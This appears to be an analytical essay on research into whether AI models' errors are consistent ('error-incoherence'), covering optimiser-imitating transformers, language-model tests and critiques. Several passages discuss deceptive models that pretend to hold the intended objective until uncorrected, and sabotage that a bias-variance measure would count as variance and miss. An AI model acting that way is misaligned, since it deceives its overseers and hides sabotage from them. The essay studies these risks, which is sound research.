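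In this weaker form, the argument is correct but doesn't show which is learned first, because systems with the right objective are just as rare. To conclude that models will learn the objective first, we would also have to assume that training pushes harder towards the right objective than towards competence. The critical post notes that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. The author replied that this work reduces the total number of errors, but that nobody is specifically trying to make the remaining errors more or less consistent.

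Hägele and colleagues have another reason to expect inconsistency, and it is easier to test. Small random deviations tend to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and many real actions are irreversible. The logarithm example in the Goodfire post describes such a correction. Whether strong models become hot messes therefore depends partly on whether they correct their mistakes faster than they make them.

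### What each argument predicts

The arguments differ most clearly in what they imply about a model that is very capable but still sometimes fails.

| If this view is right | How a strong but imperfect model fails |
|---|---|
| Competence comes first | It reaches the same unintended outcome again and again, mainly in situations unlike its training. |
| The model knows the objective without adopting it | It rarely fails in training, then deliberately pursues something else once it expects no correction. |
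| The objective comes first | It attempts the intended task and falls short, and does so less often as it becomes more competent. |
| Neither comes by default | Its mistakes change from one attempt to the next and don't serve any single goal. |

Sohl-Dickstein argues that the last kind of failure should at least be obvious throughout development, whereas a model with a consistent wrong objective might seem cooperative until the difference matters. He therefore suggests watching for the point at which intelligence and coherence begin to rise together.

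Consistent behaviour alone doesn't show which view is right, however. The regression layer with a single step size had the right objective and still made the same mistake every time, while a competent rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves on purpose. A model that is pretending to have the right objective may also look just like one that learned it first, while it expects someone to correct it.

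All four predictions also leave open whether the training objective was what developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that, if it wasn't, the difference between the two would come to account for most of the remaining error. A more capable model would match the training objective more closely and consistently, including any mistake developers made in setting it.

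## Splitting errors into bias and variance, and what the split can show

Hägele and colleagues measure whether a model fails in the same way each time, as a competent model with the wrong objective should, or differently each time, as a hot mess should. They use the bias-variance decomposition, a standard statistical tool that splits a model's error into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance).

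### One model, many attempts

Suppose the right answer to a question is the number y, and a model's answer f varies from one attempt to the next, with an average of f̄. The average squared error is then

average of (f − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f − f̄)².

The first term on the right is the squared *bias*, which depends on how far the average answer is from the correct one. The second is the *variance*, which depends on how far individual answers are from their average. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. If it instead read 2 kg too high half the time and 2 kg too low the other half, it would have no bias and a variance of 4.

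Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model several times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead gave one trained model the same task repeatedly. The attempts differ because the model's output is partly random and, in some tests, because the worked examples in the prompt change. For multiple-choice questions, the model made three attempts with each of ten sets of examples, for a total of 30 attempts per question.

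*Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues sum the variance over all questions and divide it by the error summed over the same questions.

The Brier score is one way to apply this to multiple-choice questions. We write each answer as a list, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If A is the correct option out of four, the correct list is (1, 0, 0, 0). The score is the sum of the squared differences between the answer's list and the correct list. Ten attempts might go as follows.

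| Ten attempts | Average answer | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A five times, B three times, C twice | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| A nine times, B once | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the squared bias is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The squared distance from the average answer is 0.38 for each A, 0.78 for each B and 0.98 for each C. The average over the ten attempts is 0.62.

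In the third row, the model makes only one kind of mistake, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9, because the one wrong answer differs from the nine right ones. Whenever a model chooses only one wrong option on a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its share of right answers. A high value can therefore mean that mistakes are rare rather than varied. A model that always got nine of ten questions right and always chose the same wrong option on the other would also be right 90% of the time, but its error-incoherence would be 0.

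The split also depends on the answer format. Suppose the model in the second row could state probabilities, and gave 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 every time. Its squared bias would still be 0.38, but its variance would be 0, so the same uncertainty would count entirely as consistent error. Hägele and colleagues asked some models for probabilities, to let them express uncertainty, and found the same overall pattern as with single choices.

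Their main results use a different measure of error, based on the logarithms of probabilities, but the Brier score gives similar patterns. They also scored answers as either right or wrong. The bias then depends on the most common answer, so it is 0 in the second row, where that answer is right. They don't compute error-incoherence for this version, because its bias and variance can't be averaged separately over several questions.

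### When the ratio rises and the error falls

Error-incoherence can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, and a larger one has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.25. The variance has fallen by three quarters, so the larger model's attempts differ much less. But the squared bias has fallen by 99%, so error-incoherence rises from 1/2 = 0.5 to 0.25/0.26 = 0.96.

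This is one of the main complaints in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth, which would count as extremely incoherent, and asks why that should reassure anyone. By contrast, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model, but thinks the first model would be safer because any goal it pursued without being trained to would at least change between attempts. Hägele and colleagues say they care mainly about what errors look like and only secondarily about how often they happen, so a ratio is a reasonable choice for them. But someone who wants to know how much harm a model might do also needs the separate amounts of bias and variance, since even a small share of a large error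 can be worse than all of a small one.

### How the split could bear on the order of learning

In the comments on RobertM's post, David Johnston gives the clearest argument for connecting this measure to the order of learning. If competence generalises further than the right objective, as Soares and Yudkowsky expect, a capable model with the wrong objective can still find the action that serves that objective best. It should therefore fail in the same way each time, unless choosing at random would serve the objective at least as well. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is an example of such consistent failure.

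Johnston also considers a model that picks a new objective at random for each attempt and then pursues it competently. Its failures would be inconsistent, but Johnston doubts that such a model would be stable. If it can lose track of its objective between attempts, it may also do so from one day to the next. It would then keep abandoning its projects and achieve less than it was capable of.

If competence doesn't generalise further, a strong model's remaining failures are mostly mistakes. These may be random or depend on irrelevant details of the situation, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be consistent. Johnston concludes that a very capable model with high variance and low bias is evidence against the view that competence comes first, but is unsure how strong it is.

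The strength of this evidence depends on how much more probable such errors are under one view than under the other. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a probability of 0.6 if models learn the right objective first and 0.3 if they learn competence first. Someone who began with even odds should consider the first view twice as likely as the second. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the odds rise only to 1.2 to 1. Most objections to the measure are reasons to think that the two probabilities are close.

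Low bias matters as much to this argument as high variance. A model that guesses evenly among four options has a squared bias of 0.75 and a variance of 0.75, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. Its answers vary a lot, but they are no evidence that it has the right objective.

### Consistent errors without a wrong objective

A model can also fail consistently because it lacks an ability. A calculator program that ignores everything after the eighth digit will make the same mistake whenever someone repeats a long sum, so the error is all bias. RobertM raises this objection to the experiment in which transformers learned to imitate an optimiser. The smaller models had more bias, which RobertM attributes to a lack of ability rather than a tendency to aim at something else.

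Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction confusing, because a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way, and wondered whether RobertM meant "intention". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise version, in which more of a capability never makes success less likely, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, someone choosing between investments can be too reckless or too cautious, but can't be too good at arithmetic.

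They express this with the logistic function σ, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If θ is a model's level of a capability and b is the difficulty of a task, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where a controls how sharply the probability rises. For a propensity, they use an acceptable range from b₁ to b₂:

probability of success = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

The first σ is small when θ is too low, and the second is small when θ is too high. The constant A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the range. If b₂ is infinite, θ can never be too high, and the formula reduces to the one for a capability.

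Suppose a model must choose the pot with more money, and repeatedly takes a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101. We can't tell by repeating the question whether the model likes red or can't compare the numbers, because both would give a squared bias of 2 and no variance. We can learn more by changing the question. If the model takes the blue pot once it contains $200, a mild preference for red is a plausible explanation. If we swap the colours and it still takes the pot with $100, a preference for red can't be the reason. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use deliberately easy questions like these, so that a lack of ability rarely determines the result. They found that propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and that propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone.

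Another method is to measure a model's abilities separately and then check whether it uses them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure each block any number of times with a noisy ruler. The researchers first test how accurately it estimates a single block's height. They then simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that accurately. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's actual towers 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness would be (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its actual towers are as tall on average as its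 simulated ones.

Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Bias and variance alone would not identify this kind of failure, since a careless model might make consistent or inconsistent mistakes. However, a low score doesn't show that a model has a different objective, because the model could be able to do each part of a task but unable to combine them.

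Irrelevant objects can also push a model's errors in a consistent direction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. In these grids, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. Its few mistakes therefore had a consistent direction, although it clearly hadn't replaced the goal with collecting keys. In similar tasks without keys, its moves got worse as the grids got larger and had more walls, which fits a limit on its ability.

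### Inconsistent errors from a capable system

The writer gwern makes the opposite objection, that varying one's behaviour can be the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and no strategy can guarantee a better result. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, this player's results average 0 and have a variance of 2/3. If we take 0 as the target, the player has no bias, so its error-incoherence is 1, the highest possible value. A powerful system could look equally incoherent in other settings where being unpredictable helps. Gwern adds that a language model that always wrote the same thing would be of little use for creative writing.

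This objection matters much more for forecasts about AI systems that compete with people or with each other than for measurements based on questions with one right answer. A model gains nothing by varying its answer to a chemistry question of that kind, and Johnston's argument already makes an exception for cases where randomising is useful.

Some variation may also come from the question itself. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answers look justified than a short one. Any model that reasons at length about such a question might then give varied answers.

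Deception is a harder problem. RobertM complains that Hägele and colleagues in effect assume that no model is deceptively pursuing its own objective. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model fits the framework well, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers didn't want, which is bias. That is true once the model acts on its objective, but while it is still pretending, its only errors are unintended mistakes, which could well be random and would then count mostly as variance.

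The ratio might not reveal such a model even after it stopped pretending. A model that sabotaged one attempt in ten, always in the same way, and otherwise did the task correctly would match the third row of the first table, with an error-incoherence of 0.9. Its total error of 0.2 would come entirely from sabotage, but the decomposition would count 0.18 as variance and only 0.02 as squared bias. A researcher would have to read the failed attempts to see that they all served the same purpose.

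Johnston nevertheless thinks RobertM dismisses the evidence too quickly, because there are reasons to expect deceptive models to fail consistently, but no similar reasons for models that merely make mistakes. RobertM expects both bias and variance to decrease as models improve, has no firm view on which will decrease faster, and thinks deceptive models are possible either way. Johnston considers the results only "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be confused more often than it schemes.

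### Why behaviour alone can't identify an objective

A more general result limits every test of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer can work out what an agent wants from its behaviour without already knowing how rational it is. They describe the agent by a reward function R for its objective and a *planner* p, which turns an objective into behaviour and includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. If π is the agent's behaviour in every situation, then p(R) = π.

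For any behaviour π and any objective R, there is a planner that produces π from R, namely one that ignores the objective and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any objective.

The maze agent that walks past a blue door to a red object may want red things and plan well. It may instead want doors but have a planner that mistakes red things for doors. Or it may want to avoid red things but have a planner that reliably chooses the worst available action. All three explanations predict the same steps. Further tests don't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

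The obvious solution is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the objective. Any such program must be long enough to generate the agent's behaviour, since running the planner on the objective does exactly that. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than this minimum:

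- The agent has no preferences, and its planner simply lists what it does.
- The agent's objective is to do whatever it does, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent's objective is *not* to do what it does, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

They argue that a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to be longer because it must also specify the person's biases. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to cover such differences. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but they do prove that, for any reasonable programming language, reversing both the objective and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length, so simplicity can't distinguish what an agent wants from the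 opposite.

It may still be possible to infer an objective. People constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable objective and roughly rational behaviour, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. Researchers studying AI systems also have to make such assumptions, so it matters how well the assumptions fit the system.

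The strongest assumption is that the agent plans perfectly. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an experimenter can, in principle, identify such an agent's objective by choosing the environments it acts in. But the agent must also see its whole environment and generalise perfectly to new ones, which Arghal and colleagues consider unlikely for language models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far real behaviour can depart from several standard assumptions before the inferred objective becomes wrong.

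*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a different approach, which is to learn how objectives lead to behaviour from cases where the objective is known. An agent may also act on false beliefs about its surroundings, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far those beliefs can be inferred from its behaviour.

The theorem doesn't cover evidence from inside the agent. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on their model's internal activity to find where it represented itself and the goal on the grid. They found a rough map, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with it. If an agent consistently walks to the wrong square because its map puts the goal there, its objective may still be right.

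The bias-variance decomposition avoids part of this problem because the experimenter chooses the target, so researchers can measure how far a model's answers are from the right ones without inferring its objective. They face the problem again when they interpret bias as a wrong objective and variance as unreliable competence.

### A narrower term, and two kinds of bias

Some of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", which Hägele and colleagues used without qualification for the ratio in the abstract they presented at the 2026 ICLR conference. One commenter on RobertM's post compared this to a habit criticised in a 1976 essay. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* objected to researchers giving a technical quantity the name of a familiar human trait, then announcing discoveries about the trait.

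One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. They had studied whether a model's errors are consistent across attempts, not how few errors it makes or whether the errors within a single attempt resemble each other. A model could make one wrong assumption and follow it through a long task, then make a different assumption the next time. Each attempt would be coherent in the everyday sense, but the variance between attempts would be high.

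The researchers then changed the term to "error-incoherence" in the paper. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the online summary, which they had written much more hastily than the paper, and revised it to clarify that the ratio is separate from the total amount of error and from how consistent successful attempts are. In the revised summary, Sohl-Dickstein calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures and acknowledges that the method's need for a well-defined target limits what it can show about hidden objectives.

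Hägele and colleagues also divide bias itself into two parts:

bias = bias from training + bias from specification.

The first part is the average difference between the model's behaviour and the training objective. The second is the difference between the training objective and the one the developers intended, which is a failure of outer alignment. The researchers believe this second part was negligible in their tests, where the target was, for example, the right answer to an exam question.

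When it isn't negligible, the choice of target can reverse the result. Suppose the developers want an answer of 0 but accidentally train a model to answer 3.

| | Average answer | Variance | Error-incoherence, measured from 3 | Error-incoherence, measured from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 2.5 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Stronger model | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The stronger model's errors are entirely inconsistent when measured against the training objective, but almost entirely consistent against what the developers wanted. The squared bias on that second measure has grown from 6.25 to 9. This is why Hägele and colleagues want more research on badly chosen training objectives.

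However, the split doesn't separate ability from propensity, because both can contribute to the bias from training. In a maze with blue doors, an agent that always walks to a red object adds to this bias, and so does an agent that heads for a blue door but always gets stuck in the same corner.

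## Transformers trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of different sizes to copy an optimiser as it moved, step by step, towards the lowest point of a simple function, which they had written themselves as a formula. Then they let each transformer move on its own and measured where it ended up. In their summary, they describe this as essentially training a mesa-optimiser. The experiment is their most direct evidence about whether models learn the right objective before they can pursue it reliably.

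### The function and the optimiser

The function is

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b).

The position x consists of four numbers, b is the position where f is lowest, and the matrix A determines how steeply f rises in each direction. If x had two numbers instead of four, f would look like a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at b. The researchers generated A at random but gave it a *condition number* of 50, so f curves 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest.

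The optimiser uses steepest descent with a fixed step length of 0.005. At each position it computes the gradient g = A(x − b), which points in the direction where f rises fastest, and takes the step

u = −0.005 g / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the length of g.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, with curvatures of 1 and 50, and the optimiser is at (1, 1) with the minimum at (0, 0). The gradient is (1, 50) and its length is about 50.01, so the step is about (−0.0001, −0.005). Although the minimum is equally far away along both dimensions, almost all the movement is along the steep one.

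The optimiser therefore takes about 200 steps to reach the valley floor, and by then it has covered less than a tenth of the distance in the flat direction. It needs nearly 200 more to follow the floor to the minimum. The steps to the valley floor reduce f by more than 98%, so a model that learned only the steep direction would look quite successful. Because every step has the same length, the optimiser can't stop at the minimum and steps back and forth across it.

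### Training and rollouts

To make training data, Hägele and colleagues ran the optimiser from 20,000 random starting points around the minimum, for 4,096 steps each, always on the same function. This produced about 80 million pairs of a position and the step the optimiser took from it. They held out a tenth of the trajectories to measure the models' loss on unseen data.

The transformers read and write these numbers one character at a time, using twelve tokens (the ten digits, a plus sign and a minus sign). Each number has a sign, a digit for the negative power of ten and five digits for the value. In the two-dimensional example, the position (1, 1) becomes +010000 +010000. The step, which is (−0.00009998, −0.004999) before rounding, becomes −599980 −349990, where the 5 and the 3 stand for 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. With four dimensions, each pair takes 56 tokens, and the whole dataset has about 4.5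 billion tokens.

The models are standard transformers of increasing depth and width, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Each trained for roughly 65,000 updates on batches of 1,024, about one pass through the data. They learned to predict the next token from the correct earlier tokens, a method called *teacher forcing*. During training, a model therefore always started from a position that the real optimiser had reached, and never had to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

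Training also never rewarded a model for reaching a low value of f. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to each correct token, and every token counts equally. In the example, a wrong sign on the second number of the step would take the step up the side of the valley, while an error of one in the last digit would change it by only 0.0000001. But if the model gave the correct sign and the correct last digit the same probability, both tokens would add the same amount to the loss.

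In the test, each model made a 2,048-step rollout from each of 4,096 starting points. The model predicted a step, a program added it to the current position, and the model received the result as its next input. A model that kept to the right step length could travel 10.24 units in total. The researchers used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. They allowed only signs where a sign belonged and only digits elsewhere, so every output was a valid number.

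They then calculated the bias and variance of the final points relative to the minimum. They used the function itself to measure distance, so the squared length of an offset v is vᵀAv. In the two-dimensional example, an offset of 1 has a squared length of 50 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat direction. The average squared error under this measure is exactly twice the average value of f.

### Bias fell faster than variance

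The next-token loss followed a power law in model size, so each doubling of the number of parameters divided the loss by the same factor. Larger models also reached lower values of f in their rollouts.

At every size, error-incoherence rose as the rollout went on. The smaller models followed the optimiser until they reached a tipping point, then lost the right path and stalled. Stalling reduced their variance, so their error-incoherence levelled off at a lower value than that of the larger models, which followed the optimiser for longer. In a plot of rollouts from one starting point for several sizes, the largest models matched the optimiser almost perfectly by the end.

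The main result is that both kinds of error fell as models grew, but bias fell much faster than variance, especially late in the rollout. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn "the correct objective faster than the ability to maintain long coherent action sequences".

A difference in slopes can have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that squared bias is proportional to 1/N and variance to 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters, and the two are equal in the smallest model. The largest model has about 106 times as many parameters, so its squared bias is about 106 times lower but its variance is only about 10 times lower. Error-incoherence therefore rises from 0.5 in the smallest model to 0.91 in the largest, and would approach 1 in still larger models.

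The researchers' interpretation fits Johnston's argument that a competent model with the wrong target should fail consistently. Such a model's final points would cluster tightly around the wrong place, but as the transformers grew, their errors increasingly looked like scatter around the right place.

### What the variance measures here

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so a model takes the same path every time it starts from the same point. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points. In their tests of language models, the researchers instead measure variance by giving one model the same question many times. Measured that way, every transformer in this experiment would have an error-incoherence of 0, however badly it performed.

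Comparing starting points is still a reasonable test of competence, since a good optimiser should reach the same place from all of them, but the result then depends on which ones the experimenter chooses. The paper explains only that the researchers calculated bias and variance from the final points and averaged over all 4,096. The simplest interpretation is that bias is the distance from the minimum to the average final point, and variance is the spread around that average.

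The table applies this interpretation to one dimension with a curvature of 1, a minimum at 0 and only two starting points.

| Behaviour | Starting at −2 and 2 | Starting at 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves | Squared bias 0, variance 4, error-incoherence 1 | Squared bias 9, variance 4, error-incoherence 0.31 |
| Copies the optimiser perfectly and has travelled 1 unit so far | Squared bias 0, variance 1, error-incoherence 1 | Squared bias 4, variance 4, error-incoherence 0.5 |
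| Always ends at 1, the wrong place | Squared bias 1, variance 0, error-incoherence 0 | Squared bias 1, variance 0, error-incoherence 0 |

A model that never moves from its starting point has no objective in any useful sense. Yet if the starting points are centred on the minimum, it has no bias and the highest possible error-incoherence, so it looks like a model that has the right objective but pursues it unreliably. If the starting points are all on one side of the minimum, most of its error is bias.

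If the researchers did the calculation this way and centred the starting points exactly on the minimum, error-incoherence would have been 1 before the first step and could not have risen. The reported curves do rise, so either the starting points were off-centre or the researchers grouped the final points in some other way.

If the starting points were not centred on the minimum, error-incoherence would rise along the rollout even for a perfect copy of the optimiser. In the right-hand column, it rises from 0.31 to 0.5 although both runs are heading straight for the minimum. Because every step has the same length, the average of the two points moves closer to the minimum, but the points get no closer to each other. A rising curve is therefore evidence of unreliability only if it rises more than the optimiser's own curve.

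A similar problem affects the comparison between model sizes. At the end of a long run, the optimiser steps back and forth across the minimum, and where it stops depends on where it started. Averaged over thousands of starting points, these small errors should nearly cancel, so almost all of the optimiser's remaining error is variance. The better a model copies the optimiser, the closer its error-incoherence should get to 1, whatever order it learned things in.

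The optimiser's remaining error is very small, however. In the two-dimensional example, it hops between points 0.0025 either side of the minimum in the steep direction, which leaves f at about 0.00016, compared with 25.5 at the start. This error would distort the slopes only if the largest models come close to that level. At least one of their rollouts matched the optimiser almost perfectly, so it is worth running the real optimiser from the same 4,096 points and plotting its bias and variance next to those of the models.

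### One objective and nothing to confuse it with

The right objective in this experiment is also very easy to learn. Four numbers specify the position of the minimum, and ten more specify the matrix A, which is symmetric. Even the smallest transformer has over three thousand times that many parameters. An objective such as "do what the user would want" is much harder to specify, so learning it might take far longer relative to learning competence.

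More importantly, nothing in the training data suggests any other objective. In the maze with red doors, the agent could learn to seek red things because that earned full reward. Here, all 80 million examples come from an optimiser heading for the same minimum. They would not teach a transformer to guide its rollouts reliably to some other point, which it would have to do if it became competent before learning the intended objective.

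We should therefore expect roughly this result whether or not competence usually comes first in systems with a choice of objectives, so it is weak evidence for either view.

It is also uncertain whether the transformers are mesa-optimisers. Hägele and colleagues did not examine their internals, and the task doesn't require search. A transformer only has to turn each position into the right step, which it could do with fixed rules. No one can give it a new target either, because its only input is a position, so any information about the minimum must be in its parameters. The regression networks of von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, read their task from the prompt. The transformers' "objective" is therefore a behavioural objective, which the researchers infer from where the rollouts end.

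The experiment also compares finished models of different sizes, but the researchers describe the results inconsistently. Their summary makes the more careful claim that larger models learn to target the correct objective "better than they learn to be reliable optimizers". A caption in the paper's appendix says that the models "first learn the right objective before being reliable optimizers", which sounds like a claim about the order of learning during training. The results don't support the caption's claim, because they include no measurements of bias and variance from partly trained models.

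A transformer might well learn in a different order during training. The step in the steep direction is often much larger than the others, and a model could learn to predict it before it learned the rest. At that stage, it would reliably go down to the valley floor but get stuck there. This is only a guess, but comparing finished models can't rule it out.

### RobertM's objection and Johnston's reply

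In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM attributes the small transformers' bias to a lack of ability and concludes that the experiment provides "approximately no evidence" about superintelligent systems.

In the two-dimensional valley, the same lack of ability can produce bias or variance, depending on where the model starts. Suppose a small model has learned only the steep direction. If it starts from (1, 1) or (1, −1), it ends at about (0.92, 0) both times, so all of its error is bias and it appears to have the wrong target. Starting from (1, 1) or (−1, 1), the same model ends at about (0.92, 0) or (−0.92, 0). These endpoints average exactly to the minimum, so the error is all variance and the model appears to have the right target.

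In a comment on RobertM's post, David Johnston replies that the important result is that bias falls faster than variance, and that RobertM's criticism doesn't engage with it. Johnston isn't sure the experiment is a great test of whether models learn the right targets or general competence first, but broadly considers it evidence that the right targets come first. Johnston thinks the open question is how strong that evidence is.

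Johnston is right that RobertM discusses the small models and not the trend, but RobertM's objection can be extended to it. If the small models are biased because they lack ability, then the fall in bias shows that larger models have more ability, but not necessarily that they have a better objective. The experiment would then be comparing two symptoms of incompetence, one of which disappears faster than the other. The results do support the narrower claim that these models did not start to settle consistently on a wrong target as they got better at the task.

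RobertM also objects to extrapolating from tiny models to superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein answers that scaling laws for losses often hold from toy systems to the most capable models, and that measured trends in the types of error are likely to predict how future systems behave better than thought experiments do. This is a fair defence of small experiments in general, but the familiar scaling laws track one quantity on one kind of task as models grow. To apply this result to a capable AI agent, we would also have to assume that the trend holds when moving from a four-dimensional valley to completely different tasks. Hägele and colleagues report that the effect of size on error-incoherence depends on the experiment.

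### Variations that would provide stronger evidence

The models are tiny by current standards, and Hägele and colleagues have released their code and data, so better versions of the experiment should be easy to run. The researchers don't report trying any of the following variations.

A first improvement would be to divide the spread of the final points by the spread of the starting points, so that the measure of competence doesn't depend on which starting points were chosen. A model that never moved would score 1, and one that reliably reached a single place would score close to 0, even if it was the wrong place. The distance from that place to the minimum would then be a better measure of whether the model had the right target. A model that got stuck would no longer look like one that had the right target but pursued it inconsistently.

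The researchers could also add noise during the rollout, for example by sampling tokens or slightly perturbing the position. They could then repeat the rollout many times from the same starting point, which would make the variance comparable with that of the language models.

Adding noise would also show whether a transformer corrects its mistakes. In the two-dimensional valley, suppose the optimiser is 1 unit from the minimum along the floor and is pushed 0.001 up the side. Its next step removes about a quarter of that error. With random pushes of this typical size at every step for 100 steps, the error would grow to about 0.01 without correction, but stay at about 0.0015 or less with it. A transformer that had only memorised the usual paths might do much worse than the optimiser, because teacher forcing gave it little practice at recovering.

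To find out what a model learns first during training, the researchers would have to save checkpoints and run the same tests on each. If the objective comes first, the final points of early checkpoints should scatter around the minimum, and the scatter should shrink with training. If competence comes first, the points should cluster tightly in the wrong place, and the cluster should then move to the minimum. Repeating this at several model sizes would also show whether large models pass through the same stages as small ones.

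Another variation would use many functions and include the position of the minimum in the input, which would take only 28 more tokens. The model would then have to learn both how to descend in general and which target to aim for. If it learned to descend first, it might reliably descend to some familiar point, such as the average of the minima from training, and ignore the one in its input. The regression experiments of Carroll and colleagues were similar in using many tasks and testing checkpoints, but those networks also had no wrong objective to learn.

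The most informative variation would include a misleading objective. Suppose the input contains two positions, the true minimum and a decoy, with the decoy in a more prominent place. The two positions are identical in 99% of the training examples, and in the other 1% they differ and the optimiser goes to the true minimum. The data then determine the right objective, but a model can do well for a long time by following the decoy. The researchers could test models of different sizes and at different stages of training on cases where the two positions differ.

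The researchers would also need to record how close each run comes to each target, because bias and variance alone would not be enough to interpret the results. Suppose that in one dimension the true minimum is at 0 and the decoy is at 3. A model that always goes to the decoy has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, as we would expect from a competent model with the wrong objective. But a model that goes to the true minimum in half its runs and to the decoy in the rest has an average final position of 1.5, a squared bias of 2.25 and a variance of 2.25. Its error-incoherence is 0.5, although every run reaches one of the two targets exactly.

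## Repeated measurements on language models

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues also measured error-incoherence in real language models, with at least 30 attempts per task. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the trends matter more than the exact values.

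### The tasks

Two of the tests use multiple-choice questions, GPQA on difficult science and MMLU on general knowledge. In another test, SWE-bench, the model acts as an agent and tries to fix reported problems in real software. The remaining questions concern safety, for example whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. For these, the target answer is the one the test's designers labelled as aligned.

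For SWE-bench, the error depends on unit tests, small programs that check whether the repaired software works. Suppose a task has four tests, and one attempt fails only the third while another fails only the fourth. The average error is 0.25, half of it bias and half variance. If both attempts failed only the fourth test, the whole error would be bias, even if the two repairs were wrong in different ways.

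In a check with 100 attempts per question, about 30 were enough to give a stable average for a test as a whole. They were not enough for single questions, where further attempts can still produce rare answers.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, then calculated error-incoherence for each group. It rose with reasoning length for all the models. Bias and variance both grew, but variance grew faster. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions the agent took. The Qwen3 models had nearly the same error-incoherence at every size, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

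The safety results are noisier, and for the multiple-choice version the researchers show only the sets of questions with a noticeable trend. They also asked these questions without answer options, turned each reply into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning), and measured how widely the embeddings were spread. The spread generally grew as the reasoning got longer. In an extreme case, which they chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

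These results are confounded by difficulty, because models reason longer about harder questions. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, and different models tended to reason at length about the same questions. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* therefore calls the finding trivial, arguing that models make more mistakes on harder tasks but there is no reason for them to pursue wrong goals more often, so the share of error that comes from mistakes must rise.

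This assumes that mistakes are inconsistent, which the experiment was meant to test. A hard question can also mislead a model in the same way every time, in which case harder questions would produce more consistent errors. So the result is informative about mistakes, but the commenter is right that it doesn't require any change in the models' objectives.

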